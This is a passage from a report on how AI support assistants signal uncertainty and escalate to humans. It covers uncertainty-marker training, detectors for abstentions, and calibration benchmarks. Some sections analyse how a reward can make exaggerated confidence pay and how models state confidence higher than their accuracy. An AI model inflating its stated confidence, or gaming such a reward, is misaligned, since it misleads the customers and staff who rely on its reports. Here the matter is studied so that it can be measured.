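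A tool call can also fail because it requires information the customer doesn't have. Karta's *transfer to human representative* describes a tool that needs a customer ID and a summary of the problem. Someone who got a coffee machine from a friend may not have a customer ID, so a tool like this could block the sort of unusual case that needs a person. Making such details optional would be safer.

### Training a model to use a marker

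A special marker is text with no other use, so software shouldn't mistake an ordinary sentence for it. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, created one by adding an "IDK" token to the vocabulary of existing models. They then continued pretraining on general text, about a billion tokens for the largest model, which didn't require anyone to write or label questions. The training target and the penalty for needless use worked the same way as those Huang and colleagues later used for their reject token.

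The researchers tested Mistral 7B on factual sentences with their endings removed. On sentences made from TriviaQA, accuracy among the completions the model gave rose from 52% to 73%, and it still got 52% of the whole set right. The trade-off was much worse on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where accuracy among the completions it gave rose from 36% to 78% but the share of the whole set it got right fell from 36% to 21%. This implies that it declined to complete about 74% of the PopQA sentences.

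The token still did better there than a threshold on the original model's word probabilities, which kept the same share of right answers but reached only 65% accuracy. The method didn't work for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because they lost too many of their right answers. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model from a provider can't add the token itself.

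A marker can instead be ordinary text that the model learns to use as a signal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. One writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. The other writes "uncertain" in angle brackets when it reaches a doubtful step in its reasoning.

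When asked where the founder of the National Woman's Party was born, the marker version correctly identified Alice Paul. It then wrote that it couldn't find her birthplace and added the marker. A low score at the end would not have shown which step failed.

The reward for the marker version depended on whether the answer was right and whether the marker appeared:

| Answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
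|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $3.5q$ with the marker and $5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2$ without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. For the antimony question, which the model gets right 70% of the time, the expected reward is 2.45 points with the marker and 2.9 without it. The reward also included a penalty for using the marker more than twice.

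The published counts show how often the marker appeared with right and wrong answers. Each row covers 1,100 questions, and the last two rows come from a separate comparison of two model families.

| Model | Right answers with the marker | Wrong answers with the marker | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 1% | 15% | 0.57 |
| Llama, after training | 34% | 76% | 0.71 |
| Llama, in the comparison | 41% | 73% | 0.66 |
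| Qwen2.5 7B, in the comparison | 31% | 73% | 0.71 |

Training made the marker much more useful, but the marker still appeared with about a third of the right answers. At the rates in the second row, about 4,200 of the support desk's 10,000 questions would go to staff, including about 2,700 that the assistant would have answered correctly. About 8% of the answers that went straight to customers would still be wrong.

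Guo and colleagues emphasise a more impressive figure: factual errors without a marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers. This figure comes from another test set and counts only errors that a rough automatic method classed as gaps in the model's knowledge, so it isn't the share of all wrong answers that had no marker. The paper also reports that 576 of 653 wrong answers reached the next stage, a document search. Its counts imply that only 499 of those answers had a marker, so 499 seems the safer figure.

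The errors that remain tend to be hard for this method to catch. For example, the trained model was asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point. It answered "golf" instead of "water polo", and because it gave no intermediate reasoning, there was no doubtful step to mark.

Average accuracy across six question sets rose from 18% to 29% after marker training. However, the researchers graded answers from the final answer line, and the share of replies with a proper one also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. If they counted replies without one as wrong, accuracy among properly formatted replies hardly changed (30% before and 29% after). The training may therefore have improved the model's formatting without improving its factual knowledge.

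### What the confidence score shows

Training barely changed the accuracy of the version that writes a number (34.5% before, 35.8% after), but it reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that wrote 0.358 after every answer would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the numbers it wrote after training contained some information about which answers were right. On other test sets, ECE after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133.

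It is less clear which reward produced this calibration. The first version of the paper gives $p$ points for a right answer with stated confidence $p$, and $-p$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$qp - (1-q)p = (2q-1)\,p$$

The average reward is highest at $p = 1$ when $q$ is above 50% and at $p = 0$ when it is below. On the antimony question, stating the true 70% scores 0.28 points on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40. The reward is not a proper scoring rule, because exaggerating raises the model's average score.

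The revised version of the paper gives $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, which favours honest confidence. But both versions report the same ECE figures, so a reader can't tell which formula the researchers used to train the model.

The measurements describe the trained model whichever formula the researchers used. If the model had stated only 0% or 100%, its ECE and Brier score would have been equal. They were 0.049 and 0.166, so it also used values in between. But if the researchers used the first formula, good calibration is no evidence that training with it produces honest confidence. Training may have stopped before the model reached the extremes, and more training could have made its calibration worse.

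On 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, each requiring several facts, rescaling the original model's confidence lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.166 at best. Supervised fine-tuning got ECE no lower than 0.204 and reduced accuracy. Guo and colleagues' training got it to 0.036 and raised accuracy by 3 points.

The two signals also seem to arise differently inside the model. Training the score left the model's activations at the score's position nearly unchanged, which suggests that the model already had most of the information and learned to express it. Training the marker changed the later layers much more. In both versions, disturbing the activations during earlier reasoning affected the output at least as much as disturbing them at the signal, so the signal probably builds up throughout the reasoning.

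Neither signal called a human. Guo and colleagues used them to decide when the model should search for documents and answer again. For the marker, a separate probe on the model's activations made the final decision. They tested 500 questions from each of five sets:

| Method | Right answers | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never searching | 25.9% | 0% |
| Original model, always searching | 28.4% | 100% |
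| Trained confidence score | 41.6% | 48% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61% |

On real Google queries, much of the improvement probably came from training the model to answer better, rather than just from better timing of the searches. The score version searched for only 25% of the questions but got 52% right. The original model got 29% right without searching and 25% right when it always searched.

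A needless escalation takes up staff time, so the marker could be too sensitive for calling in a person even if it works well for triggering searches, where a false alarm does little harm. A support desk might let the marker trigger a search first and escalate only if the assistant remains unsure after reading the results.

### Saying what is missing

A useful signal would call for a human and also include the reason (the terms don't cover this case), the missing information (whether the guarantee passes to a second owner) and the work so far (the assistant has checked the terms, and the guarantee lasts two years). Software can use the reason to choose the right team, and the staff member doesn't have to repeat the search.

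Some commercial tools already have a field for the model's reason for calling in a human. Twilio's *escalate to human agent* describes a tool that adds this reason to a record for the next system and lets the developer attach further details for routing. But the model may give the wrong reason, and a confident but false explanation could send a staff member to the wrong document.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to correctly identify what information a question is missing. One of their examples asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. A useful reply admits that the question has no definite answer and says that $y$ is undefined. A reply that gives a different reason is still an abstention, but it would not help anyone fix the question.

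They began with Qwen2.5 3B and fine-tuned it on 4,600 example replies. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Correct formatting earned 1 point, and the rest of the reward depended on the question:

| Question | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
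| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the correct explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" without the correct explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any other reply | 0 |

The admission combines the exact words "I don't know" in a box with a freely worded explanation for people. A simple program checks the box for those words, and a small language model compares the explanation with a reference.

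The extra points also make an unexplained "I don't know" less attractive. Suppose the model assigns a probability $u$ to a question being unanswerable, and a 50% probability to getting it right if it is answerable. If the model can explain what is missing, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering when $2u - 1 > 0.5(1-u)$, or when $u$ is above 60%. If it can't, it gets only 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and $u$ must be above about 83%.

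This reward doesn't teach the model to admit that it lacks knowledge, because even a wrong guess on an answerable question scores higher than "I don't know". So the method suits questions with missing details or false premises better than questions about an unfamiliar product.

The researchers tested the model on about 2,900 questions, most of them from parts of AbstentionBench. A stronger LLM judge graded the explanations.

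| Model | Right on answerable questions | Needless "I don't know" | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and gave the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Example replies only | 55% | 17% | 52% | 37% |
| Rewards only | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| Both, without points for explanations | 56% | 17% | 65% | 50% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
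| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in its prompt | 71% | 15% | 66% | 60% |

The model learned to explain itself mainly from the example replies. When trained with rewards alone, it gave the correct explanation in only 13% of its abstentions on unanswerable questions. When trained with both example replies and rewards, it did so in 78% without points for explanations and 81% with them.

The last row may matter more to a company than the training method. A larger model with five worked examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable, beat Abstain-R1 in every column except abstention. A company could try this in an afternoon without training anything.

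The scores for explanations depend on reference texts that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, so a reply might get no credit for identifying a real problem that the reference doesn't mention. Liang and colleagues tested mainly question answering in English, so it isn't clear how well the skill would carry over to a long conversation with a customer.

### How people respond to an admission

When the customer reads the same words as the software, those words also affect what the customer does. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) found that when a system's answers included first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted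 some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

A support desk can't assume that a hedge will always have this effect. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests expressing doubt in the first person, but it warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

More detailed signals can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a 2026 experiment on how people check AI answers, compared uncertainty cues for single tokens, relations within an answer and the whole output. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Relation-level cues led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the cues instead of checking. Cues about relations or the whole output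 also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

People also dislike getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each. Some of the answers were right and some were wrong, and most participants also saw abstentions. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with abstentions. Wrong answers scored roughly one and a half points higher than abstentions, even though participants rated them as less accurate than right answers. If developers used ratings like these as a training reward, they would teach an assistant to guess.

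Giving a reason for abstaining helped only when abstentions were rare. With two abstentions in 18 replies, a short explanation raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the system's definite answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never abstained.

The explanations in this experiment were general, such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information". They didn't specify what was missing or offer a person who could help, and participants rated the replies but didn't act on them. A customer might respond differently to "The terms don't cover second owners, so I've asked a colleague to check." Nahar and colleagues didn't test a handoff, so their results apply more to an assistant that leaves the customer without help than to one that escalates.

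The customer doesn't have to see the text that goes to the software or the staff. ElevenLabs' *Transfer to human* documents a tool that lets a voice assistant give one message to the customer and another to the person who takes the call. In the coffee machine case, the customer could hear that a colleague will check the guarantee, while the colleague is told which rule is missing and gets a summary of the conversation.

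## How reliably can software detect an admission written in ordinary language?

If an assistant calls a transfer tool or writes a special marker, software has little to interpret. But many assistants admit uncertainty only in ordinary sentences, so a detector has to read each reply and decide whether it contains an admission. Three numbers measure the detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also consider admissions. Recall is the share of real admissions that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of replies without an admission that it flags.

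### A contest from 2010

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built programs to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Linguists had marked cue words such as "may", "suggest" and "probable", and a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one cue. Some cues were whole phrases, such as "raises the question of", which expresses doubt even though "raises" and "question" don't do so on their own.

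The best program for biology papers had 85% precision and 88% recall. The best one for Wikipedia had 72% precision and 52% recall, so it missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences. The Wikipedia task was to find vague claims such as "some people claim". These claims take many forms, and the same words are often harmless elsewhere. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk, 2024) later set a new top score on the Wikipedia data with a neural network that used words and their parts of speech.

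The gap between the two tasks suggests that a detector tested on one kind of text may do much worse on another. Also, not every hedge is an admission that needs action. "The pump may need descaling" contains the cue word "may", but it could be good advice.

### Four kinds of detector

- Phrase list. The program searches the reply for fixed strings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, use 26 of them, from "i don't know" to "not applicable". They search only the final answer, which the model puts in a marked box.
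- Similarity to sample sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program compares a sentence's vector $a$ with the vector $b$ of a sample admission by computing $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, and flags the reply if the result is above a threshold.
- Trained classifier. People or a larger model label many replies, and a small model learns from them to estimate the probability that a new reply is an admission. It is fast, and the company can adjust its threshold.
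- LLM judge. The judge's prompt contains the reply and a written definition of an admission, and the judge answers "yes" or "no". The prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for AbstentionBench describes seven situations, such as false premises and unclear questions, and explains what counts as abstaining in each.

The table shows how these detectors would probably handle six difficult replies at the support desk. The entries are predictions based on how each method works, not test results.

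| Reply | Phrase list | Similarity | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer with a caveat: "The guarantee lasts two years, but the terms don't mention second owners." | Misses it | May miss it | Depends on its training labels | Depends on its definition |
| Policy refusal: "I can't help you disable the safety valve." | False alarm if "I can't" is on the list | Probable false alarm | False alarm if its training labels include refusals | Correct if its definition excludes refusals |
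| Quotation: "If the seller says 'I don't know', check the serial number." | False alarm | Possible false alarm | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| Clarifying question: "Which machine do you have?" | Misses it | Misses it unless the samples include questions | Depends on its training labels | Depends on its definition |
| Unusual phrasing: "That one's beyond me, I'm afraid." | Misses it | Probably flags it | Probably flags it | Probably flags it |
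| German: "Das kann ich Ihnen leider nicht sagen." ("I'm afraid I can't tell you that.") | Misses it | Flags it if the embedding model handles German | Flags it if trained on German | Probably flags it |

The judge is the most flexible of the four, but a better model can't settle cases that depend on what counts as an abstention. For example, AbstentionBench counts clarifying questions and caveated answers. Its judge's prompt also lists "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an acceptable response to a false premise, so the judge may count policy refusals as abstentions too. In *AgentAbstain (2026)*, a test of when AI agents should not act, the judge at first missed partial abstentions, where the agent blocked a problematic step but completed the safe ones. The researchers fixed this by adding such cases to the judge's instructions.

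A support desk handles caveats, clarifying questions and policy refusals differently, so a judge that sorts replies into these categories would be more useful than one that only detects abstention.

### How often judges agree with people

Kirichenko and colleagues hand-labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then used half to improve their judge and half to test it. The three models they tried as judges had nearly the same accuracy (88–89%) but made different mistakes. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B because it was cheap and caught the most abstentions, although GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms.

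The test may overstate how well the judges would perform in live use. The judge's prompt includes reference answers and the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that these may be wrong. A detector at a support desk would have neither the answers nor the label.

The most encouraging figures come from *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025), a paper from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It presents KnowOrNot, a tool that tests whether a chatbot abstains when its sources don't contain the answer. The researchers turned official material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving into 331 question-and-answer pairs, filtering out pairs that were too similar. They asked GPT-4o each question after removing the matching pair from its sources, so it should have abstained every time.

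| Instructions to the chatbot | No sources | All remaining pairs | Five most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a source or write "no citation" | 2% abstained | 27% | 40% |
| Rely strictly on the sources or write "I don't know" | Not tested | 49% | 61% |
| Treat the sources as someone's opinions | Not tested | 32% | 38% |

With the best combination, the chatbot still answered 39% of the questions without the relevant fact. Only about a third of those answers were even partly correct.

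Foo and colleagues used an LLM judge to count abstentions and compared three candidate judges with human labels on 340 replies. GPT-4.1 made four mistakes on the 338 replies it labelled, raising one false alarm and missing three abstentions. GPT-4 made five mistakes and GPT-4o mini made 17, mostly by missing abstentions.

This was an easier task than AbstentionBench's. The chatbot's instructions told it to use phrases such as "I don't know" and "no citation", and the judge's instructions listed the same phrases. The judge also had to answer "no" if the chatbot tried to answer "in any way, shape or form", so a partial answer with a caveat would not count as an admission. Foo and colleagues refined the judge's instructions against human labels, which could inflate the final figures if they tested the judge on the same replies.

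Li and colleagues tested a detector that first checks replies against a list of phrases, then sends any that don't match to GPT-4.1 mini. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84 of 100 replies from AbstentionBench. Thirteen of the 16 errors were false alarms, including replies that reasoned at length about missing information but ended with a definite answer, and replies that gave "No" or "Neither" as a valid answer. The annotators had little trouble with these distinctions, since all three agreed on 93 of the replies.

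| Test and judge | Replies | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | about 150 | 86% | 83% | about 9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | about 150 | 94% | 75% | about 3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 150 | 96% | 77% | about 2% |
| Foo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 338 | 99% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Foo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 340 | 98% | 88% | 0.9% |
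| *AgentAbstain* | 200 | about 94% | 100% | about 3% |
| Li and colleagues, phrase list and GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 70% | 91% | 19% |

(The false-alarm rates in the first three rows are estimates. The published figures imply that about 40% of those replies were abstentions.)

The definitions and replies differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the models. Kirichenko et al. and Li et al. also chose samples with a mix of outcomes, so their rates wouldn't carry over exactly to ordinary traffic. Still, the table suggests that detection is fairly easy when the assistant uses agreed phrases and much harder when a reply contains both doubt and a firm answer.

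*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models (2026)* reports a similar tendency for its automated judge to label too many replies as abstentions. The judge's labels matched a person's on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge labeled the reply an abstention.

A company can probably avoid some false alarms by giving the detector only the model's final reply. Doubt in the model's reasoning may still be useful as a separate warning that the answer is wrong.

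*Refusing the Impossible (2026)* reports that its judge's labels matched human labels on 94% of 138 replies to coding requests, and that the judge found every refusal people had labelled. The researchers first labelled the replies without seeing the judge's output, then reviewed every case where they disagreed with it. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, and leaves any shared mistakes uncorrected.

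### Phrase lists compared with judges

Direct comparisons of phrase lists and judges on the same admissions of ignorance are hard to find, but Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough one. Their detector flagged 43 replies, 19 through the phrase list and 24 through the judge. Annotators found 33 abstentions in the whole sample, so the list's recall was at most 58%, which assumes that all 19 of its flags were correct. The combined detector's recall was 91%. Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms mostly to the judge, so the list was probably more precise.

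*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs (2026)* also found few false alarms from a phrase list, with only four in an audit of 4,500 replies from experiments with unanswerable questions. However, the labels came from an LLM-assisted review, with an author checking the uncertain cases. The low number of false alarms also doesn't show how many refusals the list missed. The researchers later replaced the list with an LLM-assisted method for their main results.

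Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) also provide some evidence from chatbots about to go into service, but it concerns policy refusals. In *Measuring What Matters*, they tested two GovTech chatbots with requests the bots should refuse, such as those for illegal or hateful content. They found that LLM judges were the most effective way to detect refusals, partly because a single judge worked for both chatbots, but they give no error rates. They warn that ready-made classifiers are trained on generic data and may miss the way a particular chatbot refuses.

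Running a phrase list first and a judge second, as Li and colleagues do, seems sensible. The list catches the obvious cases with almost no computation, and the judge finds admissions that are worded differently. However, the judge can't correct the list's false alarms, because it only receives replies the list hasn't flagged.

### Why rare admissions produce many false alarms

If admissions are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 500 of the support desk's 10,000 replies contain an admission, and the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It correctly flags 450 replies and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500. Staff receive 925 cases, and fewer than half contain an admission.

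If $\pi$ is the share of replies that contain an admission, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

Precision here is 49%. If half of all replies contained an admission, the same detector would have 95% precision. Admissions often make up a large share of the replies in benchmarks, so precision measured on them can be much higher than a support desk would get.

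Applying the rates from the human comparisons to the same 10,000 replies gives very different workloads:

| Recall and false-alarm rate taken from | Real admissions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 490 | 48 | 91% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, GPT-4o | 385 | 190 | 67% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 415 | 855 | 33% |
| Li and colleagues | 455 | 1,805 | 20% |

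The first row depends on a single false alarm among 210 replies, so the true number could easily be several times higher.

One remedy is to run a second detector on only the flagged replies. If it had the same 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate as the detector in the example, and the two made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 405 real admissions and about 24 false alarms. Precision would rise to 94%, while recall would fall to 81%. Two detectors with similar instructions probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

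Accuracy can hide this problem. The detector in the example classifies 94.75% of the replies correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

### Intercom's escalation router

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, uses a trained classifier on live conversations with its assistant, Fin. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a router that chooses between handing the customer to a person, offering to do so and letting Fin continue. The router reads the whole conversation and any rules the business has written, such as a rule to hand over questions about specific orders. Its task is broader than detecting admissions, because an angry customer or a request for a person can trigger a handoff even if Fin has expressed no doubt.

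Intercom first used an LLM for these decisions, but wanted faster responses and more control over the thresholds. Its replacement uses ModernBERT, an encoder model that turns text into vectors instead of writing a reply. Three small classifiers use those vectors. One chooses among the three actions, one picks a reason from eight categories, and one estimates whether each of the business's rules applies. The last averages the vectors of each rule's tokens and turns the result into a probability. Intercom trained all three together on 4 million examples.

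The router's decisions were 97.4% accurate on an evaluation set, and its reasons were 97% accurate. In service, the new model handles about 90% of cases and an LLM handles the rest, mostly very long or complex conversations. Yarullin reports a statistically significant rise in the share of conversations resolved when the new system was tested live against the old one. Detection was half a second faster, and the cost per resolved conversation fell by about 3%.

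This is a company's account of its own product, and Yarullin gives no precision or recall, no size for the rise in resolutions, and no share of conversations that needed a person. If only 3% needed one, a router that never escalated would be 97% accurate. An earlier version learned from an LLM's decisions, and Yarullin doesn't say who labelled the final evaluation set, so the reported accuracy may partly measure agreement with another model. The live test is better evidence that the router works as part of the product, but a higher resolution rate doesn't show that the right customers reached a person.

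### Checking the detector after a change

A detector's error rates apply only to the assistant and instructions they were measured on. If an update makes the support assistant write "The terms don't cover this" where it used to write "I don't know", a phrase list would miss most admissions. Escalations would fall, and the company might conclude that the assistant had improved. A sudden change in the share of flagged replies is therefore a reason to read some of the assistant's replies.

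Goh and colleagues advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator" against human labels. They also point to the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for deciding whether an LLM's labels can replace a person's. The people labelling the replies shouldn't see the detector's decisions, and they need a written definition of an admission that covers caveats, refusals and clarifying questions. The company should keep the replies it uses to improve the detector separate from those it uses to test it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

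Precision is easy to check because staff can label a sample of flagged replies. Recall is harder to check because missed admissions are rare among the unflagged replies. In the earlier example, only 50 of the 9,075 unflagged replies contain an admission, so a random sample of 400 would include about two. If reviewers found exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed admissions would be about 5 to 160, so recall could be between about 74% and 99%.

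The company can collect admissions more cheaply with KnowOrNot's method. It can remove a document from a test copy of the assistant, ask questions that depend on that document, and have people label the replies. If the assistant abstained on 61% of these questions, as GPT-4o did in the best case, 400 replies would contain about 240 admissions, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about 4 percentage points. This method covers only missing facts, so the company would need other test questions for ambiguous requests and refunds that need a manager.

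Intercom's engineers also reviewed conversations where the old and new routers disagreed, which helped them find unusual cases. Reviewing disagreements is a good way to find faults after a change, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the company still needs a random sample of conversations.

The judge needs the same checks as the assistant, because a provider may update the model behind it. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled replies shows whether its decisions have changed. Kirichenko and colleagues found it crucial to turn off random sampling in the judge, which also makes two runs easier to compare. If the judge still does well on the old replies but poorly on new ones, the assistant's wording or the customers' questions have probably changed.

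## Does stated uncertainty track how often the model is wrong?

A detector can identify every admission of uncertainty correctly and still send the wrong cases to staff, because a model's admissions may have little to do with where it makes mistakes. A wrong answer can sound confident because the model has no internal sign of the error, or because it has internal signs of doubt but still states 95% confidence. Prompts and training can get the model to express doubt when those signs exist, but catching an error without them requires an outside check.

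Early results were encouraging. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model can learn to state probabilities that correlate with being right, and Kadavath and colleagues reported that the large models of the time were reasonably well calibrated on question answering. Later findings were more mixed. According to the review in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Tian and colleagues got meaningful estimates in 2023 just by asking models for a probability. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated probabilities were often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that the wording of the request made a substantial difference.

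### Stated numbers in recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. It could open only the documents that held the answer in one condition, and had to find them in the full collection in the other. Sánchez grouped the answers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into four confidence bands, which allows a rough estimate of calibration and discrimination.

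| Model and documents | Right | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 89.4% | 91.8% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Fable 5, full collection | 80.5% | 88.2% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 82.9% | 98.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full collection | 78.9% | 97.7% | 0.19 | 0.57 |

(The AUROC estimates treat answers in the same band as ties, so they miss any difference between, say, 95% and 99%. Four of Fable 5's answers had no numeric confidence, and the table leaves them out.)

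Fable 5 does better on both measures. Suppose the model had the full collection and a company sent a person every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. Staff would check 37 of Fable 5's 118 answers and catch 14 of its 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would check 5 of 123 answers and catch 4 of its 26 errors. A higher threshold would help only if GPT-5.6 Sol is wrong more often at 97% than at 99%, and the bands don't show whether it is.

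A model that states nearly the same confidence on every question can look well calibrated when the questions are easy. On a separate quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% of the answers right. It stated about the same confidence on the financial documents but got only about 80% right. A company that tests calibration on its easy cases could therefore get a very misleading result.

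The table probably makes both models look somewhat worse than they are, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format. For example, it marked "$8.4M" wrong when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full collection had a stated confidence of at least 80, but that share fell to about 50% in a provisional rescoring. The test is also small, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already have successors.

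Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scores many more models on 2,500 very hard expert questions. It measures calibration by the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. When the test came out, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. The top model in late 2026 gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39 points.

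Most of that large apparent improvement in calibration could come from knowing more answers, since a model that got 54.8% right and wrote "94%" after every answer would also have an error of 39 points. The second-ranked model is a clearer case of progress. It gets 46.5% right with an error of only 20 points, so its average confidence can't be above 67%. The third has almost the same accuracy but an error of 51 points, about what it would get by always writing "97%". Two models with similar knowledge can evidently differ a lot in how they state confidence.

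These questions tend to exaggerate overconfidence, because the developers selected ones that earlier models had got wrong. Errors in the reference answers may add to this, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is then marked wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a July 2025 FutureHouse investigation, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

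ConfidenceBench reports better results. Its 200 multiple-choice questions cover precise arithmetic, physical scenes that require mental simulation, single words from well-known books, and unknowable facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2026 and before. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

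The Brier score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so if it had written "82.7%" every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Part of that was easy, though, because a quarter of the questions were unknowable, and the models usually treated them as guesses and wrote "25%".

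Discrimination can also vary a lot between models on the same task. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81. When the researchers instead showed Gemini its own answer and measured the probability it gave to "True", its AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance. The model had useful evidence about its errors in both cases, but only its stated confidence revealed it.

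### Are hedges more reliable than numbers?

Most assistants give no number unless asked, so their wording may be the only sign of doubt. To compare words with numbers, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) scored the confidence that hedged sentences convey in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had five people rate each of 10,000 uncertain sentences from four models, removed unreliable ratings, and trained a small model to predict the average rating from the text. Its typical error on new sentences was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

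They then asked models questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using three prompts. One only asked the question, another also told the model to hedge when uncertain, and the third asked the model to give its confidence as a number.

| Model | ECE: ordinary wording | ECE: told to hedge | ECE: number | AUROC: ordinary wording | AUROC: told to hedge | AUROC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
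| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

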